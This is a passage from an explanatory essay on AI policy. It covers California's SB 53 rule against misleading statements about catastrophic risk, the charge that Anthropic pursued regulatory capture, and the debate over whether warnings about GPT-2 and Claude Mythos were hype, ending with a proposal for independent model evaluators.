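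SB 53 also has a claim-based rule that applies whatever a model can do. A developer above the computing threshold may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models, unless the statement was reasonable in the circumstances and made in good faith. In principle, this covers invented danger as well as false reassurance. A company that honestly but slightly underestimated the risk would probably not violate the rule.

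### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture means an industry shaping its regulation to suit itself, for instance by asking for rules that smaller competitors can't afford. In October 2025 David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of pursuing a regulatory capture strategy "based on fear-mongering". The company had endorsed SB 53 a month earlier.

In a related charge about publicity, Marcus's *The revenge of Claude Mythos* describes the pattern as "scare, hype, release" and points out that Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark, who co-wrote the GPT-2 announcement, later moved to Anthropic. Others may also gain from alarm. Peter Swire, a cybersecurity professor, told Scientific American that security vendors and corporate security chiefs have a rational incentive to stress the worst consequences.

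SB 53 fits the capture theory poorly because its heaviest duties fall on companies with more than $500 million in revenue, including Anthropic, and it leaves start-ups largely alone. A company trying to shut out small rivals would want the reverse. The theory could fit other proposals better. A licence that required years of expensive testing would favour companies that already had large compliance departments, and strict rules on publishing models could remove free alternatives. Even without a new law, Anthropic's restricted release gave some of the world's largest technology companies an early advantage in securing their products.

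The publicity theory explains GPT-2 better than Mythos. In 2019 the full GPT-2 model did little visible harm, and critics had good reason to ask for evidence. In 2026 a government institute with nothing to sell measured much of the ability that Anthropic had advertised in Mythos, then found a stronger version of it in a competitor's models. People who treat every warning as criti-hype would have been wrong about Mythos. The same people issued both warnings, which is unsurprising because those who in 2019 expected language models to become dangerous were likely to look for the danger later.

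The August report shows that a company's reassurances need testing as much as its warnings do. Companies now largely decide who may test their unreleased models and what the testers may publish. Legislators could give independent evaluators a legal right to examine the models and the internal evidence, and let a regulator decide which details are too sensitive to publish. This would help expose both exaggerated and hidden dangers, so sceptics should welcome it as much as people who are worried.
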